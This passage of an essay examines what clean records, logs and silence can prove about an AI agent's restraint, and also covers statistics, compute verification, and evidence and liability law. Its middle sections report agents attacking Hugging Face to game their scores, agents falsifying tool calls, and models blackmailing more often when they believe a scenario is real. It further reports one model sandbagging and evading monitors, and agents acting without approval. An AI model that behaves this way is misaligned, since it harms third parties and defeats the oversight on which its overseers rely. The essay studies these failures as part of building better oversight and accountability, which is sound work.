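Both numbers on the right are hard to obtain. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes on-chip meters that would count clock cycles or something similar. Without such meters, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), there is no simple way to deduce how fast a chip is computing, even with analogue sensors.

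*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a verifier could check the declared work by re-running part of it. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a developer might declare 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The declaration would then omit a third of the actual work for an innocent reason, and hidden work could produce the same discrepancy.

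A secret payment order needs far less computation than a secret training run. Help Net Security's figures for FlashProve imply that one GPU can process about 7,900 tokens per second (110 × 72), or 21 billion in March. If the accounting of that computation is accurate to within 1%, the unaccounted 1% is enough to read about 100,000 invoices of 2,000 tokens each. This type of accounting could make a large undeclared training run implausible, but it can't rule out a second accounts agent.

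*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves a cluster of AI machines. This fits small actions better, since a payment order has to leave the machine however little computation it took. But it would work only for clusters the verifier knows about. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests requiring developers to report their AI systems and get approval before using them, even internally. An operator willing to run a secret copy would probably also leave it out of the report.

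### Blocked or declined?

Suppose the gate works perfectly and twelve invoices from unlisted suppliers arrive in March. A careful agent would check the list and hold all twelve, while a reckless agent would order all twelve payments and the gate would reject them. The bank statement would be the same in both cases, so an auditor couldn't use it to tell which agent the company has.

The result is nearly the same if the gate is imperfect. If it has a 99% chance of stopping each forbidden order, independently of the others, the chance that it stops all twelve of the reckless agent's orders is 0.99¹², or about 89%. A clean bank statement then raises the probability that the agent is careful from 50% to only 53%. With no gate, the reckless agent would have made the payments, so a clean statement would have ruled it out.

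The gate's record of rejected orders does distinguish the two agents, with twelve entries for the reckless one and none for the careful one. But a reckless agent that knows about the gate may not send orders it expects the gate to reject, and then its record would be empty too.

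## What do runs in which nothing went wrong say about restraint?

A company without an attested gate might defend its accounts agent by citing its record. Suppose the agent has completed 10,000 runs, each covering one invoice, and the bank statements show no payment to an unlisted supplier. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the invoices came from unlisted suppliers.

### Counting opportunities

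Let p be the probability that the agent pays an unlisted supplier when it has the opportunity. If the opportunities are independent, the chance of no such payment in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the agent's true rate were above the bound, a clean record of this length would occur less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

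If all 10,000 runs counted, the bound would be 0.03%. But suppose 9,970 of the invoices came from approved suppliers, so the agent had no chance to break the rule. Only the other 30 runs count, and the bound is 3/30, or about 10% (9.5% without the approximation).

An agent that pays unlisted suppliers at 5% of opportunities has about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of making no such payment in 30 opportunities. To rule out a 5% rate with 95% confidence, the company would need 59 opportunities without a payment. At three opportunities per thousand runs, that takes almost 20,000 runs. Ruling out a 1% rate takes about 300 opportunities, or 100,000 runs.

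Three things can make the bound worse:

- **Missed violations.** The calculation assumes that every forbidden payment would have come to light. If only half would have, the bound doubles to 19%.
- **Unopened invoices.** If the agent never opened 6 of the 30 invoices, only 24 are evidence of what it does when it sees one, and the bound for those is 12%.
- **Easy cases.** If only two of the 30 suppliers pressed for payment, the bound for suppliers who do so is 78%.

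### When thirty opportunities are really three

The formula treats each invoice as a separate trial. But suppose the 30 invoices arrived in three batches of ten, and the agent decided once per batch how to treat new suppliers. The company then has three independent observations, and the bound rises to 63%. (The approximation 3/n would give 100%, so it is useless for such small numbers.)

Shared causes can also last much longer than a batch. All 30 decisions may have depended on one line in the agent's instructions, which the next update may remove. Every copy of an agent shares the same model, so a thousand copies that behave well under one set of conditions might all behave badly under another.

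### The agents that did not join the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the records, and their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.)

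OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack, mostly to try to learn how the exercises were scored. The evidence doesn't show that the other 500 declined to join.

METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90% joined, so at most 53 stayed out. The other 450 or so non-participants were outside this group. Newcomers during the attack also joined quickly, so most of the 450 probably had no opportunity to join, because they had stopped running before it started or arrived after it had died down. This is an inference, since METR doesn't divide the non-participants by reason.

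The report describes one agent that decided not to take part because it recognised another agent's activity as malicious. Others held back from particular actions. One had a key that would have let it delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines. It left them alone because of the ethical risks, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the board whether it could e-mail a dataset's owner to request access, and did not send the e-mail after a different agent vetoed the idea as social engineering.

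Even less is known about the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board, because METR studied only those that did. Agents usually found it while looking for a way around an impossible exercise. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its exercises are impossible. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 30% of them had an impossible exercise, that is 6,000, five times as many as used the board. Some of those that didn't use it may have seen a chance to cheat and declined, while others may have run out of time or never thought of looking.

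The attack also shows that the independence assumption can fail. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. Within hours of one agent confirming a way into Hugging Face's systems, participation rose to over 90%. An observer who treated the first count as independent evidence would have concluded that about 80% of the agents could resist.

The agents also had a common origin. About 95% of the attackers ran on a single research model, and the rest ran on OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), OpenAI traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the attack. The 700 participants are therefore closer to one or two observations of a model than to 700 separate decisions.

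In about 1,300 transcripts, METR also found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what was going on, but none in which one did. Some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had nobody to tell, although they didn't look for a way to report. OpenAI could have made the lack of reports much easier to interpret by giving every agent a working address for them.

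OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If they had also blocked it, the same agents would have produced hundreds of runs with no intrusion, and none of those runs would have shown restraint.

### What the other 112 runs show

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents from seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

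The total hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the last 44 runs were split evenly, each of the five models had about nine. Nine runs without an incident are consistent with an incident rate of up to 28%, which is higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5, so the test can't show that these models are more restrained than Mythos 5.

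All 122 runs had open internet access, so in one sense every agent could have gone out of bounds. But a less capable model may not have been able to, and an agent that could solve the exercise as intended had little reason to try. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This probably gave it more reason to go out of bounds, although agents also did so in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI's summary doesn't break down the 112 runs without such actions by any of these factors. Those runs are good evidence that the actions did not happen, weaker evidence that the agents had the opportunity to take them, and almost no evidence that the agents declined to.

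The rule was also unclear. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and some systems that were out of scope, but did not explicitly say how they could use the open internet. An agent that attacked nobody may have inferred the limit correctly, or the question may never have come up.

These runs were not independent either. One agent left accounts and files that later agents found and used, and it posted public messages inviting others to collaborate. A run that started after those messages appeared had an opportunity that earlier runs lacked.

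The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but the runs seemed uneventful until 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI then checked all the runs with automated scans and expert review, so its count of 10 is more trustworthy than a count of alarms would have been.

### One model, four rates

On 28 September AISI reported that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The Next Web reports rates of 29.2% for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

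OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a version of ExploitGym that gives a model a difficult or impossible task to tempt it to go beyond its assigned scope. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without production safeguards and Astra 0.0%.

Sol's rate also varies widely between tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested in its ordinary cybersecurity evaluations sometimes tried to cheat.

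| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cybersecurity evaluations | Attempting an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal | 12.6% | No figure |
| AISI's runs with live internet | Taking unsanctioned action against real targets | 2.9% | No figure |
| AISI's simulation | Completing an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym test | Going beyond the assigned scope | 48.2% | 0.0% |

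Sol has no single rate of rule-breaking, because each rate applies to a particular kind of opportunity. A company that wants to know how often Sol breaks the rules when handling invoices has to test it on invoices.

One of several possible explanations for the disagreement about Astra is ability. The simulation counted completed attacks, so a run in which the agent tried and failed would count as quiet. Suppose both models attempt an attack in 40% of runs, and Astra succeeds in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%. Astra would then complete an attack in about 29% of runs and Sol in about 6%, although they are equally willing to attack. The other 71% of Astra's runs would include failed attempts, so they don't measure how often it declined.

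Astra's training may also have taught it to avoid situations like the Hugging Face attack without making it more restrained in others. The tests may have used different versions of the model. How much 0.0% shows also depends on the number of opportunities. With 30, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, and with 1,000, about 0.3%.

AISI's simulation is still better evidence about restraint than a count of ordinary runs, because its designers gave the agent an opportunity to overstep. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that Astra pursued out-of-scope actions in a minority of cases even when its instructions stated the limits explicitly, so unclear instructions can't explain all of the violations.

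### When an agent recognises a test

A staged opportunity is informative only if the agent treats it as it would a real one. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

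An agent can behave very differently when it recognises a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and asked it to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because whatever led the model to its conclusion may also have affected what it did next. But an agent with those rates would have a 13% chance of getting through 30 recognised tests without a violation, and would still misbehave in more than half of the cases it believed were real.

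If the accounts agent recognises 24 of 30 staged invoices as tests, only the other six are evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the bound rises from about 10% to 39%.

These measurements are from 2025, and newer models may be better at recognising tests or at hiding that they have recognised them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, but this doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted.

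Knowing that it is being tested can also make an agent behave worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a test, had read the paper describing it, and broke into a real company to improve their scores. In AISI's incident, the agents may have believed that the people they were deceiving were part of the exercise. AISI calls its evidence on this mixed, and the technical paper that Willison quotes says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real. An agent that thinks its surroundings are fictional may behave worse than it would at work, just as one that thinks it is being watched may behave better.

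The accounts office could reduce the problem by mixing staged invoices into the agent's normal queue. If it added 25 a month, it would have 300 in a year, enough for a bound of 1% if the agent can't tell them from real ones and the other assumptions hold. The staged suppliers would need convincing details, such as working websites, and someone would have to stop any payment before it left the bank.

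### Reading the agent's reasons

In the Hugging Face case, an agent's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, was sometimes the only way to tell restraint from calculation. An agent called 49903 prepared to tamper with the scoring of its own exercise, then deleted its preparations minutes before submitting. From its actions alone, it seemed to have reconsidered breaking the rules. But in its reasoning, it estimated that tampering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and carried perhaps a 20% risk of failing the task. It held back because the odds were poor, which does not count as restraint here.

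The reasoning was also candid. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their authorised scope, and some asked whether it was ethical. The reasoning was in one respect a better record than the list of actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, mostly as small experiments, but a search for agents manipulating their own reasoning to fool the scorer found none. METR isn't sure why, but one possibility it raises is that the models may not have learned to treat their reasoning as something a scorer reads, because OpenAI tries not to train them on their chains of thought.

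Reasoning written beforehand is probably also better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards. Axios reports that the models AISI caught cheating often failed to admit it when questioned, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

However, an agent can write down an ethical concern and still act against it. Agents that questioned the ethics of the attack usually joined it anyway, and METR found that such concerns rarely limited what they did. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then noted that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, and continued. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (2026) describes similar behaviour in independent tests of Astra, which sometimes asked for permission, received no human approval and carried on. Anyone who read only the request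 would have wrongly concluded that Astra had held back.

The transcripts of the attack were so long that METR delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One did not say clearly that a misleadingly labelled code submission was malicious. METR could not rule out that the agents had lied in some of their analysis, though it noticed no specific case.

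### Astra's less revealing reasoning

On 3 September OpenAI said that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when instructed to do so during sabotage tasks. Futurum Group adds that Astra's reasoning is shorter and more compressed, which gives monitors less to examine.

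This mainly weakens the evidence from clean reasoning. Suppose that half of all agents with a good record would pay an unlisted supplier if they thought nobody would notice, and that such an agent's reasoning reveals this 80% of the time. If an agent's reasoning shows nothing suspicious, the probability that it is one of them falls from 50% to 17%. If the reasoning reveals it only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to 41%. An admission is strong evidence in either case, because an agent has little reason to invent a bad motive.

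The same problem affects one of OpenAI's arguments that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The number of flags alone can't show whether Astra misbehaved less often or the monitor caught less of its misbehaviour. If Sol misbehaved in 100 runs and the monitor caught 80, Astra would get 40 flags if it misbehaved in 50 runs and the monitor caught the same share, but also if it misbehaved in 100 runs and the monitor caught only 40. Weaker detection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because OpenAI's monitoring covers actions as well as reasoning.

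*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* similarly objects that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning sign. It also argues that OpenAI is too confident that Astra can't hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for continuing to read the reasoning. It has seen no evidence of such hidden messages and infers that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If a model has to write out a long plan to carry it out, a monitor can find the plan. The evasion also occurred mostly when testers told the model to evade, and in OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers and treats this as a second layer of protection behind alignment. It also accepts that it needs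 methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

Holding an invoice takes little reasoning, so this may be the kind of task where the accounts agent's written reasoning is least reliable. The company can check the stated reason by rerunning the 30 held invoices in an isolated copy of the system, several times each, with and without their suppliers on the approved list. If the agent consistently pays 18 of them once the supplier is listed but still holds the other 12, the missing approval did not decide the outcome for those 12, even if the agent wrote "supplier not on list" each time.

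## Who bears the doubt when the record is silent?

An auditor who lacks a record can return the verdict "undecidable", but a court has to decide for one side, so it needs a rule about who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

When the record is silent, the claimant normally loses. In a civil case, the claimant has to show that their version is more likely than not, so the defendant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says American courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Such carelessness is often a failure to act, and most of the evidence is in the company's own files.

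### When a missing entry counts as evidence

American courts let a party prove that something did not happen by pointing to a record that doesn't mention it. vLex's *Absence Of Business Records* gives the example of a stolen rental car. To show that no customer had rented the car at the time, a witness can testify that a search of the company's computer found no rental.

Such evidence has its own rule because it may count as hearsay, a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it states. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) makes an exception for records that a business makes as a regular practice, at or near the time, using information from someone with knowledge. Rule 803(7) extends the exception to a missing entry, on three conditions:

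1. The party offers the gap to prove that the matter did not occur or exist.
2. The business regularly kept a record of matters of that kind.
3. The opponent does not show that the source of the information or other circumstances make the record untrustworthy.

The third condition used to leave open who had to show that a record was untrustworthy. Rule 803(6) in the U.S. Code (2011) required only that nothing indicate a lack of trustworthiness. The later wording in Carolina Academic Press' *2019 Cumulative Supplement* (2019) makes the opponent responsible for showing a lack of trustworthiness, and Rule 803(7) changed in the same way. North Carolina's version of Rule 803(7), quoted in UNC School of Government's *Absence of Records [Rule 803(7)]*, also requires that the business regularly preserved such records.

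Suppose an accountancy firm runs the accounts agent for a client, and the client sues over the unreported €8,000 duplicate. If the firm's log of outgoing messages shows no report, the client can offer that gap as evidence that the agent sent none. The inference is strong because the firm had every reason to record any report. The firm would have more trouble using its log to show that the agent paid no unlisted supplier. If card payments made through the browser tool leave no entries, the firm doesn't regularly record them, and the second condition fails. Even when a gap meets all three conditions, the rule only lets the jury hear about it, and the jury can still decide that the log is wrong.

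A party can accept a record as evidence and still dispute what its omissions imply. In the bank-fraud case that Quimbee's *United States v. Muñoz-Franco* describes, the defendants agreed that the board minutes were admissible but objected to prosecutors relying on what the minutes left out.

It is also unclear whether Rule 803(7) applies to a harness's log. Many American courts hold that output a machine produces by itself isn't hearsay, because no person made a statement. If the log counts as such output, it needs no hearsay exception, but the opponent can still ask whether the harness regularly recorded events of that kind.

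### When the log itself is gone

English courts have long drawn inferences against people who withhold evidence. In Armory v Delamirie (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. When the goldsmith did not produce the stones in court, the judge told the jury to assume they were of the best quality.

Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in its version of 2015, is gentler with lost electronic records. A court first has to answer three questions:

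1. Should the party have preserved the information because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable?
2. Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it?
3. Is it impossible to restore the information or get it from another source?

If all three answers are yes and the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure that harm. It may presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it. In that case, the court may also decide the whole lawsuit against that party.

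Suppose the accountancy firm deletes its logs automatically after 90 days:

| What happened to the log | Likely result |
|---|---|
| It expired on day 90, and the client first complained on day 130 | No sanction, because the firm had no reason to expect a lawsuit |
| The client complained on day 80, and the firm forgot to stop the deletion | A measure to cure the harm, such as letting the client tell the jury about the loss |
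| The client complained on day 80, and a manager deleted the log to keep it out of court | A presumption that the log was unfavourable, or judgment against the firm |
| The firm lost the log, but the model provider has a full copy | No sanction, because the client can get the same information from the provider |
| The agent used a tool that never wrote a log | No sanction, because there was nothing to lose |

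The drafters limited the presumption to intentional loss because a record lost by accident may have favoured either side. They also worried that fear of sanctions made companies keep far too much. These concerns are reasonable, but the rule often still gives a careless operator the benefit of the doubt, and an operator that never records anything faces little risk under it.

A warning can start the duty to preserve evidence before anyone sues. According to Axios, more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack. After that request, OpenAI could hardly claim that it had not foreseen litigation.

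### An agent's conclusion as evidence

Suppose the log is gone and the bookkeeper testifies, "The agent told me there were no duplicates." According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin sees a gap in how American evidence law handles such testimony. Experts must show that the AI tools they rely on are reliable, but no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

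Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would place doubt about the reliability of AI output on the party offering it in court. Judge Jesse Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) sets out a May 2026 redraft, which covers AI output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The party offering it would have to show, ordinarily by calling an expert, that it rests on sufficient facts and that reliable methods produced it. A draft note advises judges to ask what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. An operator with no logs would therefore find it harder to use its agent's conclusions in court.

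The rule is a long way from taking effect, if it ever does. The advisory committee decided in May 2026 not to recommend it yet, after a public comment period that ended in February, and the revised version would need a new round of comments. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that any version was more than three years away. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at a hearing on 15 October struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

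The definition would matter for the accounts agent. "These invoices are not duplicates" is a conclusion an expert might give, but "Message sent at 10:02" is an ordinary log entry, which the proposed rule would probably not cover.

### Europe's presumption of a defect

The European Union has gone further for injured consumers. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) It expressly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

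The €8,000 duplicate falls outside the Directive because only natural persons can claim, and only for injury, damage to property that isn't exclusively for professional use, or the loss of private data. Suppose instead that a tenant buys an agent that watches the water sensors in her flat and closes the valve when it detects a leak. A pipe bursts, the valve stays open and the water ruins her furniture.

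She still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the Directive helps her in several steps:

1. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the provider must disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The court limits this to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.
2. If the provider fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
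3. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of this kind typically results from such a defect.
4. If the provider does disclose its logs but the case is too technical for her to prove without excessive difficulty, she has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The provider can rebut each presumption, for instance by showing that the valve had rusted open.

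The Directive also requires courts, when judging whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" is defective, to consider whether it failed to do so. The tenant can therefore base a claim on an omission, without finding a wrong action in the log.

Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains that the disclosure duty exists because manufacturers know more about their products than claimants do, an advantage that has long defeated claims about complicated products. But the duty covers only evidence the provider has. If the provider deleted the log a year ago, the presumption for refusing to disclose may not apply. The recitals, the explanatory text at the start of the Directive, partly address this problem by treating a product as defective, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise, if it lacks a means of logging that the law requires. That doesn't help if the law requires no logging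 for that type of product, or if the agent did write a log and the provider let it expire. The tenant would then have to rely on step 4.

### What the AI Act requires in a log

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Each party must keep only the logs under its control, so who must keep a log can depend on whose server holds it.

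The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the time people have to sue. The Product Liability Directive gives a claimant three years from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. A provider could meet the AI Act's minimum, delete a log after seven months and face a claim two years later.

The content of the logs is a bigger problem. As *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out, Article 12 doesn't specify which records settle a given claim. Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applications, which is a high-risk use, and an applicant believes the agent never read hers. A log with an entry for each application the agent scored might satisfy Article 12. If hers isn't there, the agent may have skipped it, or it may never have arrived. To tell which, she would need a list of every application received, and Article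 12 doesn't clearly require one.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a database. The log must record at least the times of each use, the database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It need not include the input data from searches that found nothing. This protects passers-by from having their faces stored, but makes it harder to prove that the system missed someone.

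### Requiring a "nothing to report"

Requiring regular reports is a simple way to make silence easier to interpret. If the accounts agent has to report only when it finds duplicates, a day without a message could mean that there were none, that the agent missed one, or that the reporting address wasn't working. If it has to send a statement every day, a missing statement is a breach that anyone can see the next morning.

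British company audits work partly in this way. Under the Companies Act 2006, auditors must report any failure by a company to keep adequate accounting records. In a standard audit report, they list this and similar matters and state that they have "nothing to report" on them, so shareholders don't have to infer good records from silence. An auditor who writes this without having checked has made a false statement, which is usually easier to prove than an omission.

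Courts also accept an official's signed certification that "a diligent search" found no public record of something, under Federal Rule of Evidence 803(10), as shown in U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2012). A prosecutor who plans to use such a certificate must give notice so that the defendant can insist on questioning its author. The search matters as much as the result, since an official who searched the wrong files would also find nothing.

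For the same reason, the agent's statement should describe what it checked. "No exceptions" is nearly worthless. "Received 41 invoices on 12 March, compared all 41 with the past year's, found no duplicates" is more useful because the client can compare the count with its incoming mail, and one duplicate from that day would prove the statement false.

Auditors distinguish between checking that recorded events happened and checking that the record includes every event. To check completeness, they typically start with something outside the ledger, such as delivery notes, and look for the matching entries. Someone checking the agent's statements should likewise start with the invoices.

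These statements are weak because they become routine. A harness could send the same sentence every day whether or not the agent had opened the folder. A person who has to sign may be more careful, but after 200 days without a duplicate she will probably sign without looking. Planting an occasional duplicate would show whether anyone still checks.

### Records that regulators can demand

Under Article 21 of the AI Act, authorities can ask the provider of a high-risk system for its logs without waiting for a lawsuit. Ofcom used similar powers in its investigation of X.

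Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. From 1 January 2028, large developers must have an independent third party audit their compliance every year, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the threshold for this duty at $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Illinois law with earlier ones in California and New York, which rely mainly on what developers disclose about themselves.

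SB 315 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to submit regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The state can't tell from the absence of an incident report whether an incident occurred, but it knows at once that something is wrong when a summary doesn't arrive. A summary of risks doesn't state that no incident occurred, though, and requiring such a statement would have added little work.

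The audits will do little for someone harmed by an agent's silence. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that it gives private parties no right to sue. Penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, at most 0.6% of a covered company's revenue. The law also focuses on the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. And an auditor who sees only the developer's records can't detect what they leave out.

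### Three ways to charge the gap

The accountancy firm's client says the agent never reported the duplicate. The firm says the agent did, and the log that would settle the dispute no longer exists.

**The client bears the doubt.** The client has to prove that no report came, and it loses without other evidence. This is the ordinary rule. It takes little effort to apply, and it protects the firm from clients who ignored the report and now deny receiving it.

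The main objection to making the client bear the doubt is that it rewards poor records. Suppose good logs would show the agent at fault in 30% of disputes, with €8,000 at stake in each. A firm that keeps such logs pays an average of €2,400 per dispute, while a firm that keeps none pays nothing unless its clients have other evidence. Companies already have reasons to avoid keeping records. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes an expert witness for the manufacturer 3M who produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history midway through a deposition, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury put 30% of the fault on 3M in a $61.5 million verdict. Nobody knows how much the chat history contributed, but some lawyers will conclude that their clients should keep less.

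The firm bears the doubt. It has to prove that the agent sent the report, and if it has no log, it pays. Agency law offers a precedent, since a human agent has to show in a dispute that she disclosed enough. The firm now pays €8,000 per dispute without logs and €2,400 with them, so keeping logs saves €5,600 per dispute.

That saving is much smaller for a small firm. If each client brings one dispute every 20 years, a firm with one client saves €280 a year and a firm with 100 clients saves €28,000. An outside archive that costs €1,000 a year is well worth buying for the large firm, but the small firm is better off without it, even if that means occasionally paying for a failure that may not have happened.

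The firm would also have a reason to record everything for years, including staff e-mails and the bank details of people unconnected to the dispute. It might set the agent to report every slight resemblance between invoices, and the bookkeeper would then soon stop reading the reports.

**The doubt follows the record.** Whoever could reasonably have kept the missing record loses on the point it would have settled. Yao's proposal to hold missing records against the party that controls the log goes in this direction. The result depends on which fact is in dispute:

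| Disputed fact | Missing record | Who could have kept it | Who loses the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duplicate reached the agent | Log of incoming invoices | The firm | The firm |
| A report reached the client | Log of the client's mailbox | The client | The client |
| The model noticed the duplicate | Copy of the model's reply | The firm or the provider | The firm, which may have a claim against the provider |
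| The bookkeeper would have acted on a report | None | Nobody | The client, under the ordinary rule |

This seems the fairest of the three, because each party can avoid the loss by keeping its own records. It is also the hardest to apply. After a loss, nearly any record looks like something somebody should have kept, and a judge would need to understand the system well enough to say who could have kept it. Small operators have a particular complaint, because they often rent the whole agent, including its harness, and can't change what it logs or how long the provider stores the logs.

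The parties can avoid much of this by agreeing in advance which records to keep. The contract could require the firm to keep its log of incoming invoices and sent reports for three years, the client to keep its mailbox log for the same period, and the provider to keep copies of the model's replies. Anyone who loses a listed record bears the doubt about what it contained, and nobody bears it for not keeping an unlisted one. To protect privacy, the list could include invoice numbers, dates and hashes but not message text. A small firm with one client has little power to make a large provider sign such a clause, so a regulator would probably have to set the list for those firms.
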